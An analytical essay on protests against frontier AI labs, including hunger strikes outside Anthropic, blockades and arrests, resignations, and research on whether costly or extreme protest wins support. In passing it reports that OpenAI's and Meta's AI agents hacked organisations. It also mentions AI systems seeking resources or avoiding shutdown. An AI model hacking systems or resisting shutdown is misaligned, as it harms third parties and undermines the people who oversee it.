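The closest thing to a concession came four months later, when Hassabis spoke in favour of a joint pause at Davos. Nothing connects his remark to the strike, and he may have held the same opinion before Trazzi arrived.

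Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* noted in March 2026 that Reichstadter's strike had failed to pause the development of Claude. One man could hardly have expected to do that, but he also failed to get even an hour-long meeting with Amodei.

Reichstadter hoped to reach Anthropic's employees as well as its chief executive. In a video call with Sheremet, he told the biblical story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. Anthropic was a sensible target because many of its staff already worried about the technology. Trazzi later said that DeepMind employees had supported his own strike internally. Several people have since left the two companies over safety, but none is known to have left because of a hunger strike.

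### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after its shares started trading. His main demand is that the company stop working on recursive self-improvement. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) describes eight conditions, any one of which would end the strike if met.

| Condition | Who could bring it about |
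|---|---|
| Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products | Anthropic |
| Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty | Anthropic |
| Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training | Governments |
| California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the country | The governor or the president |
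| Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions | Researchers |
| Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours | Nobody in particular |
| Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as improving human cognition | Callender |
| His health deteriorates beyond limits he has set | Nobody, but Callender chose the limits |

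The product warning is the easiest of these for Anthropic to provide. It would explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, describe the Hugging Face attack, and state how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction. Anthropic could hardly call the heading absurd, since its own prospectus contains a similar warning. But companies are expected to list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus, and far more people would see a warning on Claude. Rivals wouldn't have to display one, at least until Callender takes the same demand to OpenAI, as he plans to do next.

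Sky Parker joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that several other supporters sat with them on Thanksgiving at a table laid with empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately answer Davis's request for comment. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to Pho.

On the eighth day, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards first, and that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The strike is very unlikely to have caused the delay, because Shaya Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, had already mentioned a delayed training run in a letter published on the strike's fourth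 day, and a company would need more than four days to rearrange its largest project.

The delay didn't meet any of Callender's conditions, because smaller research projects continued. Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit on full recursive self-improvement but regards stopping completely as unfeasible or undesirable, according to Mathur (2026) in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*. Callender and Amodei therefore both want to restrain the same activity but disagree about whether Anthropic should continue it in the meantime.

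### How a hunger strike puts pressure on its target

A hunger striker directly harms only herself, so it isn't obvious why her target should give in. One reason is that the strike shows her resolve. Each day without food is a further sacrifice, which Quek calls an instalment cost, and someone who only wanted a photograph in the newspaper would probably stop after the first few days.

Ignoring a starving person at its door may also make a company look callous, whereas ignoring a letter is an ordinary business decision. Callender is counting on this, and said that a long strike would be "bad press for Anthropic", according to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*.

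Finally, the strike sets a deadline. Managers can leave a petition unanswered for years, whereas nobody can live without food indefinitely. The target has a selfish reason to concede if:

chance that refusing leads to serious harm × cost of the blame > cost of conceding

Prisons often satisfy this condition. A prison controls the striker's food, medical care and contact with the outside world, and she can't leave. If she dies, officials have to explain why they let a prisoner starve. Suppose, with invented figures, that refusing her demand creates a 20 per cent chance that she dies, and that her death would cost the prison £2 million in legal claims and inquiries. Refusing would then cost £400,000 on average. If she is asking for her letters, handing them over would cost almost nothing.

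A company that ignores a protester on the pavement has much less to fear, because she can go home whenever she likes and most people will hold her, her family or her doctors responsible for her health. Suppose her death would do $100 million of damage to the company's reputation, but the chance of it is only 1 per cent because she has promised to stop in time. The expected cost of refusing her demands is then $1 million. If a company with $50 billion in annual revenue agreed to a product warning that reduced sales by a tenth of a per cent, it would lose $50 million a year. Halting all research would cost it far more.

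Callender's health limits reduced the pressure on Anthropic, because its managers know that the strike will end even if they concede nothing. But removing the limits wouldn't achieve more, because the demand is too expensive to grant. Even if serious harm to the striker were certain, the company in this example would rather lose $100 million by refusing than give up its main business. It would also worry that conceding to one striker would encourage others to strike with new demands.

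### What prisoners have won

A prisoner's position is different, as a British case from January 2026 shows. Umer Khalid, an activist with the banned group Palestine Action, was in Wormwood Scrubs prison in London awaiting trial over damage to military aircraft. He ended his hunger strike in hospital, gravely ill, after refusing food for 17 days. Common Dreams' *Facing Imminent Death, Final Palestine Action Prisoner Ends Hunger Strike in UK* reports that the prison's governor had agreed to meet him. The prison then gave him mail and clothes it had withheld and lifted restrictions on his visitors.

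The governor could easily grant all of this herself. Khalid and his fellow strikers also objected to the ban on their group and to their imprisonment without trial, and the governor had no power over either. Common Dreams is sympathetic to the strikers, but its account fits the formula well, because Khalid won small concessions from the person responsible for his care.

States have also tried to avoid choosing between conceding and letting a prisoner die. In July 1909 Marion Wallace Dunlop, a British campaigner for women's votes, refused food in Holloway prison, and the authorities released her after 91 hours. When other suffragettes copied her, the government force-fed them, which caused a scandal. In 1913 it passed a law allowing prisons to release weakened strikers and rearrest them once they had recovered. Women over 30 who met a property qualification won the vote in 1918, but historians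 disagree about how much militancy contributed.

Margaret Thatcher's government took a harder line in 1981, when Irish republican prisoners demanded, among other things, the right to wear their own clothes. She said that Bobby Sands, the first to die, had chosen to take his own life. Ten men died before the strike ended that October. Three days later the government allowed prisoners to wear their own clothes, and it granted much of the rest over time. It had accepted ten deaths rather than appear to give way, so a small demand does not guarantee that a target will concede.

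Anthropic needs neither a force-feeding policy nor a new law to escape pressure from a hunger striker. It can wait.

In 1968, during a long strike against California grape growers, the American farm workers' leader Cesar Chavez fasted for 25 days to recommit his own union to non-violence, rather than to frighten the growers. Thousands of supporters came to see him, and Senator Robert Kennedy joined him at the end. The main growers signed contracts with the union in 1970, after a national boycott had cut their sales. Chavez's fast helped hold together a movement that could hurt the growers financially, whereas the AI strikers have no comparable boycott behind them.

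### The trouble with success rates

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often hunger strikes work. In *Starving for Change* (2008), the sociologists Stephen Scanlan, Laurie Cooper Stoll and Kimberly Lumm used press reports to study hunger strikes between 1906 and 2004 more systematically. But reporters don't cover every strike, so any success rate calculated from their stories could be misleading.

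Suppose that 1,000 people go on hunger strike and 200 of them win something. If newspapers report 80 per cent of the successes and 20 per cent of the failures, the record will contain 160 of each. A researcher using that record would find a success rate of 50 per cent, when the true rate was 20 per cent. The error can also go the other way, because newspapers are more likely to report on a prisoner who dies after two months without winning anything than on one who gets her blankets back after two days.

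The success rate also depends on how success is defined. Khalid's strike got him his mail and visits but did not get the government to lift the ban on Palestine Action. Hunger strikes look far more effective if any partial concession counts as a success than if they must meet every demand.

Even a perfect record of past hunger strikes would be hard to apply to Callender. The best-known successes involved people in custody or leaders with large followings, and he is neither. People who fasted outside a company and asked it to abandon its main product would be a more useful comparison, but there are probably too few of them to calculate a reliable success rate.

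### Sacrifice or fanaticism?

The strikes may still be evidence of the strikers' sincerity, because few people would go hungry for weeks for a cause they didn't believe in. Outsiders can't easily verify that a striker isn't eating in private, although at least one person fasting against superintelligence has livestreamed his protest. Trazzi's fainting is some evidence that he was fasting.

Publicity is the most plausible other motive, though a sincere striker would want it just as much, because a protest is meant to attract attention. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered Reichstadter and Trazzi, and Trazzi went on to lead a campaign. But a month without food is a lot to endure for a few articles.

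Observers may accept that a striker is sincere and still discount his warning, because extreme sacrifice can look like fanaticism. Reichstadter had fasted for 14 days in April 2022 to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. That June he spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest against the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. He is therefore very unlikely to be pretending to care about AI. But because he takes drastic action over several causes, his strike is weaker evidence of how AI compares with other dangers than a cautious person's first hunger strike would be.

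A hunger striker's temperament has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, so calling him a fanatic doesn't refute his warning. His sincerity is also little evidence of danger unless he knows something that observers don't. Reichstadter relies on public warnings from experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and from Amodei himself, which observers can read without him. Trazzi's background in AI research gives his opinion more weight, but he too was protesting against models he hadn't worked on. Their strikes may do more good by leading people to read the experts' warnings for themselves.

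### Is a hunger strike blackmail?

Critics of hunger strikes often call them moral blackmail. A striker in effect tells her target to do as she says or be blamed for her suffering. If this worked, companies and governments would give in to whoever was willing to suffer most, and that person might be wrong. Someone who believed AI would soon cure cancer could refuse food outside the same office until Anthropic trained its models faster.

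The objection is strongest when the striker threatens to die and demands a major change of policy. It is weaker when she asks for something she may already be owed, such as an explanation, and promises to stop before she is seriously harmed. Trazzi's demand was modest because he asked DeepMind to act only if its rivals did the same. Callender's request for a warning is also fairly modest, but his request that Anthropic stop all research is not.

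Reichstadter would probably reply that Anthropic is the one using coercion. He told The San Francisco Standard that the company was building a technology that endangered him and his children, and that its own chief executive acknowledged the danger. If that is right, he is resisting a risk that Anthropic imposed on him without his consent. But refusing food can't settle whether he is right or whether Anthropic is right in its argument about less careful rivals.

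A related complaint is that a hunger strike makes people look like villains if they don't give in, which may be unfair to a company that takes the risk seriously. Nearly every protest accuses its target of wrongdoing, but the accusation is harsher in a hunger strike, which could make it harder for sympathetic employees to discuss the demand calmly with their managers.

### Danger to other people

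The most serious objection to hunger strikes is that a striker who chooses to risk her own health may lead more vulnerable people to risk theirs. Reichstadter inspired Trazzi, and Sheremet joined in. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old activist who visited Reichstadter outside Anthropic, said she might strike too. When Dazed asked Trazzi whether more people might risk their bodies or freedom, he answered, "That's the goal".

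Imitators may be younger, older, ill or in despair, and a campaign based on the claim that everyone will soon die could attract people who already find it hard to cope. Morgan describes Sam Kirchner, who founded Stop AI with Reichstadter and isn't known to have taken part in the hunger strikes. Friends said he was under great stress and consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. In November 2025 he hit the group's new leader in a dispute over money, reportedly said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me", and disappeared. He was still missing three months later. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, urged activists to find him and to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027.

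The man's crisis gives campaigners a reason to look after one another and to discourage anyone who seems distressed from taking extreme action. This single case doesn't show that apocalyptic messages caused his crisis, let alone that hunger strikes would have the same effect. Stop AI has since sought advice from members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group that tries to build mutual care into its activism.

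Some people who share the strikers' fears think their movement should assume that anyone who risks her life for it has miscalculated. There is a good statistical argument for this. Suppose a hunger strike would do no good, and 100 activists each estimate its value with random errors. About half will overestimate it, and the one who goes on strike will probably be among those who overestimated it most. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. It implies that someone considering a strike should give a lot of weight to the decisions of people with the same goals who chose not to strike.

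Strikers can reply that the danger is manageable if they see doctors and stop when told to, but these precautions don't protect a stranger who reads about the strike and fasts alone. Trazzi did stop, and by saying so publicly he set a better example than if he had carried on. Callender's health limits are sensible for the same reason.

### Protesters who accept arrest

Other protesters risk arrest rather than their health. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. Members of Stop AI sat down in front of the doors. The police arrested four people at the request of the building's owner and released them with citations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. One of the four was Reichstadter,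 who had left Stop AI by then.

A citation is a much lighter burden than a month without food, but the penalty can grow. Wynd Kaufmyn, a former professor at City College of San Francisco, helped block OpenAI's entrance on 22 February 2025. A jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one over free speech concerns. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that she was sentenced to 14 days in jail and would serve seven. The court also imposed fines and fees that she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

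An arrest is easier to verify than a fast, because the police and the courts keep records. It can also lead to a public hearing. Stop AI hoped to use its trial to present the risk of extinction to ordinary people. In November 2025, an investigator for its lawyers served Sam Altman with a subpoena on stage at a public event. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testified as an expert witness for Kaufmyn. Kaufmyn said the verdict made her "disappointed in humans", but the jurors had to decide whether she had broken the law, and they could have convicted her even if they shared her fears.

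Unlike fasting beside a door, blocking it also inconveniences other people, which gives the company a reason to call the police and critics a reason to talk about the disruption. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law for this kind of protest. Neither the hunger strikes nor the blockades have led any company to stop work on superintelligence. Kaufmyn now plans to put more effort into City Hall because she thinks legislators are the ones who can make the companies stop.

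## Do costlier acts reach more people and win more support?

The size of a sacrifice is a poor guide to how many people will hear of it. Daniel Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI in 2024, and Guido Reichstadter went without food for a month outside Anthropic. Both attracted far less attention than Jacob Coxon did in September 2026 by giving up shares he hadn't yet earned. Some of the protests that attract the most attention also lose support.

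### Four measures of reach

An act can reach people in four ways, and it may do well on one measure and badly on another.

| Measure | What would show it | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| People who hear of the act | Views, news stories, surveys of who has heard of it | One person can account for several views |
| People who change their minds | The same poll questions before and after | Other news may have moved opinion |
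| People who join | Volunteer sign-ups, donations, turnout at marches | Some people sign up and do nothing more |
| Decision-makers who respond | Replies, hearings, bills, changes in company policy | A politician can reply without doing anything |

View counts are a rough measure of how many people hear of an act. Coxon's post had over 170 million views by the following week, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, but that number doesn't measure how many people believed him or how many already agreed.

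It is hard to measure how many minds Coxon changed because so many people were worried before he spoke. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. If so, a poll asking whether AI is dangerous could miss most of Coxon's effect. It would be more useful to ask people whether a candidate's position on AI would change their vote.

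Decision-makers responded to Coxon quickly, but not all of them agreed with him. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired his courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. China dismissed American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Understanding AI expected no new AI law before the end of the year, partly because the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess. Congress has since had several proposals to slow frontier AI or ban automated AI research, according to Rodriguez, in *It’s still up to us in 2027*. These proposals are a stronger response than interviews, but they won't slow AI development unless they become law.

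### 681 volunteers in a week

Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in frontier AI development, doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July. They reached 681 in the week of Coxon's resignation. These are the best figures on people joining. The Guardian published them in October 2026, in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted and Srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* summarised.

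That is nearly seven times the earlier rate, and about one new volunteer for every 250,000 views of his post. The figures presumably come from PauseAI itself, and it isn't clear which volunteers they include. PauseAI Global and PauseAI US recently split after a bitter dispute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Signing up also takes less effort than acting afterwards, although Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, said many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give the cause far more of their time. A London march in November drew hundreds of people, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*, but more than 300 had already marched there in February.

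Factors other than Coxon's sacrifice also contributed to the jump. His message was unusually stark, whereas Mrinank Sharma's resignation letter, seven months earlier, had been vague. Senior colleagues publicly confirmed what Coxon said about staff beliefs. According to Hindustan Times, he had sought advice from people in AI safety before he resigned, and they quickly spread his message. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, which probably brought in some volunteers directly.

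The audience was also already receptive. In August the campaign group WeMove Europe launched a petition, *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026), asking the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause. The petition opened with the news that Meta's AI had hacked a company, the third such incident in a few weeks by the group's count, and added that even the people building AI wanted governments to slow the race. Coxon hadn't yet resigned, so the petition must have been referring to earlier warnings from people in the industry.

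These causes probably multiplied one another's effects, so the credit can't be divided among them. Suppose that frightening news, a stark message and a resignation each double the number of volunteers, together raising it from 100 a week to 800. If any one of them were missing, the number would be 400, so each accounts for half of the 800, and the three shares add up to 150 per cent. One volunteer's account is consistent with such a combination. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender in London, told The Guardian she had joined a protest group after a summer of growing alarm, first at the Hugging Face attack and then at Coxon's warning.

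Earlier resignations show that a sacrifice alone isn't enough to reach many people. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he had left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and few people outside the field noticed. But resigning probably did help Coxon reach more people, because it gave journalists an event to report. His colleague Evan Hubinger had held similar fears for some time but made headlines only the day after Coxon quit. A resignation could draw coverage this way even if the person gave up very little.

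### Extreme protests

Protesters on the Berkeley campus once blocked the psychologist Matthew Feinberg's path. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review, he supported their cause but found it hard to sympathise with them, and he wondered whether other people reacted the same way.

Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020), in *The activist's dilemma*, tested this in six experiments, three of them preregistered, with 3,399 participants in total (Dolan, 2020, *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*). Participants read about movements on the left and right whose members protested either moderately or in more extreme ways, such as blocking highways or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported a movement less if its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less.

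Sympathisers reacted in much the same way. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Activist's Dilemma* describes an experiment in which liberals read about protesters who blocked a road to keep Donald Trump's supporters from reaching a campaign event. The blockade reduced the liberals' support for the protesters. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme protests against Trump even made people more willing to support him.

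In the last three experiments, participants thought the extreme protests were immoral, so they felt less emotional connection to the movement and identified with it less, which lowered their support. But in a pilot study of 121 activists, all but seven were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action, and they generally thought it would increase public support.

James Ozden objects that these experiments leave out the main advantage of extreme protest. The researchers showed every participant a protest, but in real life many more people hear about a blockade than about a quiet march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that extreme protest may therefore win more support in total even if it wins less per view. His argument amounts to a simple formula:

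change in support = number of people who hear of the protest × average change per person

Suppose 100,000 people hear of a march and 2 per cent of them become supporters, a gain of 2,000. If five million hear of a blockade and it wins over only 0.1 per cent, the gain is 5,000. But if the blockade instead puts off 0.1 per cent, the movement loses 5,000 supporters, and the extra coverage has increased the loss. So Ozden's argument holds only if extreme protests win people over on balance, and the backlash Feinberg described suggests that some don't.

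*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (DeWeerdt, 2025) reports research suggesting that extreme climate protests make people dislike the protesters but may increase concern about climate change. The second finding conflicts with most of Feinberg's results on causes. A group that blocks a road should therefore expect to become less popular, but it can't be sure whether it will help or hurt its cause.

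AI campaigners have the same disagreement. Pull the Plug, the London group that Emma joined, disrupts industry events. In September one of its members stood on a chair at an AI conference and made an angry speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram, but the group has only about 300 members. Fournes calls such direct action "extremely counterproductive" and thinks it lets the labs portray the whole movement as criminal. However, he was speaking partly of climate activists who glued themselves to roads, and interrupting a conference is much milder. PauseAI recruited more than twice as many people in a single week as Pull the Plug has members, without disrupting anything, although it is older and larger, and Coxon's resignation had just brought it much of its publicity.

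### When the protester is the only one hurt

These experiments concern protests that hurt or inconvenience other people. Participants objected when they thought protesters had harmed people or restricted their freedom. A researcher who resigns does neither, apart from leaving her team short-handed, so the results give little reason to expect a backlash against her. Kraft-Todd and colleagues' solar panel experiments suggest she might win support instead, since volunteers who had followed their own advice persuaded more people.

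A hunger strike is harder to classify. It blocks nobody's path, but people who regard it as blackmail may think the striker is restricting the company's freedom. Even people who don't consider it immoral could be put off. In all six experiments, support fell because people identified less with the movement, and many people may find it hard to identify with someone who stops eating over a technology that they themselves use at work. Most people can more easily imagine leaving an employer they no longer trust. A hunger strike may therefore win less sympathy than a resignation even if the striker suffers more, though only an experiment comparing the two directly could establish this.

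Blockading an office is the closest match to the experiments. When Wynd Kaufmyn helped block the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters, she risked arrest but also got in other people's way. Public opinion can move towards protesters, even extreme ones, if a state violently represses them, according to Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same*. Kaufmyn's punishment is unlikely to have this effect, because she received a jury trial and a sentence of only 14 days.

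### Can radicals help moderates?

A radical group might make other groups in the same movement look reasonable, even if it makes itself unpopular. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the radicals make the whole movement look bad.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In the first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The first group's goal and tactics varied between participants. It wanted either to improve conditions on farms or to end all use of animals for food, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails on delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. Everyone read the same description of the second group, which was moderate. A second, preregistered experiment used climate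 groups and 1,656 participants, and its radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| Support for the moderate group | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| When the other group was peaceful | 5.01 | 69.3 |
| When the other group used radical tactics | 5.25 | 73.2 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In both experiments, radical tactics by one group made the moderate group more popular. The effect is small, since a difference of 0.14 standard deviations would move an average participant from the 50th to about the 56th percentile of opinion. In the climate experiment, people's willingness to sign the moderate group's petition or attend its event also rose, from 48.9 to 53.1.

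In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points, four times as much as they raised support for the moderate group. A radical demand lowered the radical group's support by 1.93 points, but it didn't reliably help or hurt the moderates, who gained only from the contrast in tactics. If AI campaigns work the same way, a group could lose more support by demanding an end to all AI research than by the way it protests.

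Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured this result, because participants read about both groups within minutes and could easily notice a contrast. Every participant also read about two groups, so the experiments can't show whether a moderate group is better off alongside a radical group than on its own. And nobody tried to blur the distinction between the groups, as a company's lobbyists might.

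By this account, a hunger striker would help PauseAI only if people saw her tactics as radical and PauseAI's as moderate by comparison. The experiments didn't include protesters who harmed only themselves. A hunger striker might shift attention to the danger without making anyone else look more moderate.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The movement faced an extreme version of this problem after the Molotov attack on Altman's house in April 2026. Transformer reports that police found a manifesto in the suspect's backpack with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public forum. PauseAI condemned the attack.

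Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) described the questions that both groups, which campaign peacefully, faced in the days after the attack on Altman. It quoted Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, as warning that it is easy to conflate people who campaign for regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, came close to doing this. The short article covered the Altman attack alongside Stop AI's protests, the disappearance of the group's founder, and a gunman who fired 13 shots at an Indianapolis politician's house and left a note reading "no data centers".

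The experiments suggest that moderates should distance themselves from violence clearly and quickly, as PauseAI did. Simpson and colleagues think that doing so might strengthen the contrast between moderates and radicals, and that moderates could lose support if opponents convinced the public that the two groups were really one. They tested neither prediction, and the fictional radicals in their experiments did nothing as serious as firebombing somebody's home. Arson could also kill people, which is a much simpler reason for campaigners to condemn it.

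The attack doesn't seem to have damaged PauseAI's recruitment for long, since sign-ups doubled that summer and then rose much further, though they might have risen faster without it. Transformer found many people outside the AI world joking about the attack or praising it online, and one asked where to contribute to the suspect's bail. These commenters are a poor sample of the public, and their approval of an attack on a rich executive doesn't imply support for a pause. Their approval could still encourage imitators. Lubrano told The Guardian that more people may turn to violence if governments don't meet rising demands for accountability over AI.

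### Who can afford to act

The acts that best demonstrate sincerity, such as resigning from a frontier lab, are available to very few people. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence.

| Act | What it requires | Who is likely to be left out |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning from a lab | A lab job, and savings or another offer | Nearly everyone, and lab staff with dependants or employer-sponsored visas |
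| Signing an employee letter by name | A lab job and some confidence about keeping it | Recent recruits and staff on visas |
| Going on hunger strike | Good health and weeks of free time | People who are ill, carers and most people with jobs |
| Travelling to a march | The fare and time off work | People who live far away or earn little |
| Signing a public statement | A name and an email address | Hardly anyone |

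People who make sacrifices will not be typical of everyone who is equally worried. Suppose 10,000 people share the same fear, and 1,000 of them have a year's savings and no dependants. If 5 per cent of this group and 0.2 per cent of the other 9,000 give up their jobs to campaign, 50 campaigners come from the first group and 18 from the second. A tenth of the worried people then supply nearly three quarters of the campaigners. Someone who judged the movement by its campaigners would wrongly conclude that most of the people who share the fear have savings and no dependants.

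Something like this may already be happening. Transformer described the crowd at the Stop the AI Race march in March 2026 as mostly men and nearly all white. Hindustan Times reports that AI's boosters regard Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies, and they point to his supporters' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. The charge is harder to make against a crowd with less in common. Pull the Plug and PauseAI's London march in February attracted picture-book illustrators and people worried about data centres as well as people who feared extinction, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*

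Campaigns can help more people take part by paying their expenses. PauseAI US's *Fundraiser for PauseCon DC* asked donors for $500 to fly two elementary school music teachers from Boise, Idaho, to Washington, where volunteers would meet their representatives and demonstrate. The teachers still gave up their time. Full pay makes it easier for people to afford to take part, but it removes much of the sacrifice. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reports that a campaign called Irreplaceable offered organisers $2,000 a week to help arrange student walkouts, and that a sceptic called it astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign disguised as a spontaneous one. A paid organiser may be sincere, but observers can't learn much about her conviction from her turning up.

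Grassroots groups still appear to be short of money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that they have received far less than the rest of the AI safety field. Gates used to run such a group and was appealing for donations, so the claim needs independent support. Wealthy insiders can help without appearing in public. For example, an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry backs Pull the Plug. That person may be giving up a lot of money without convincing anyone, because nobody knows who they are.

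Signing a statement requires little, so a statement can show how widely people share a concern. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Progressive Democrats of America. None of these organisations could have shown their concern by resigning from a frontier lab. Their endorsement doesn't prove that their members agree, let alone that they would give anything up, but a senator can see from it which organised groups of voters she might annoy by ignoring the issue.
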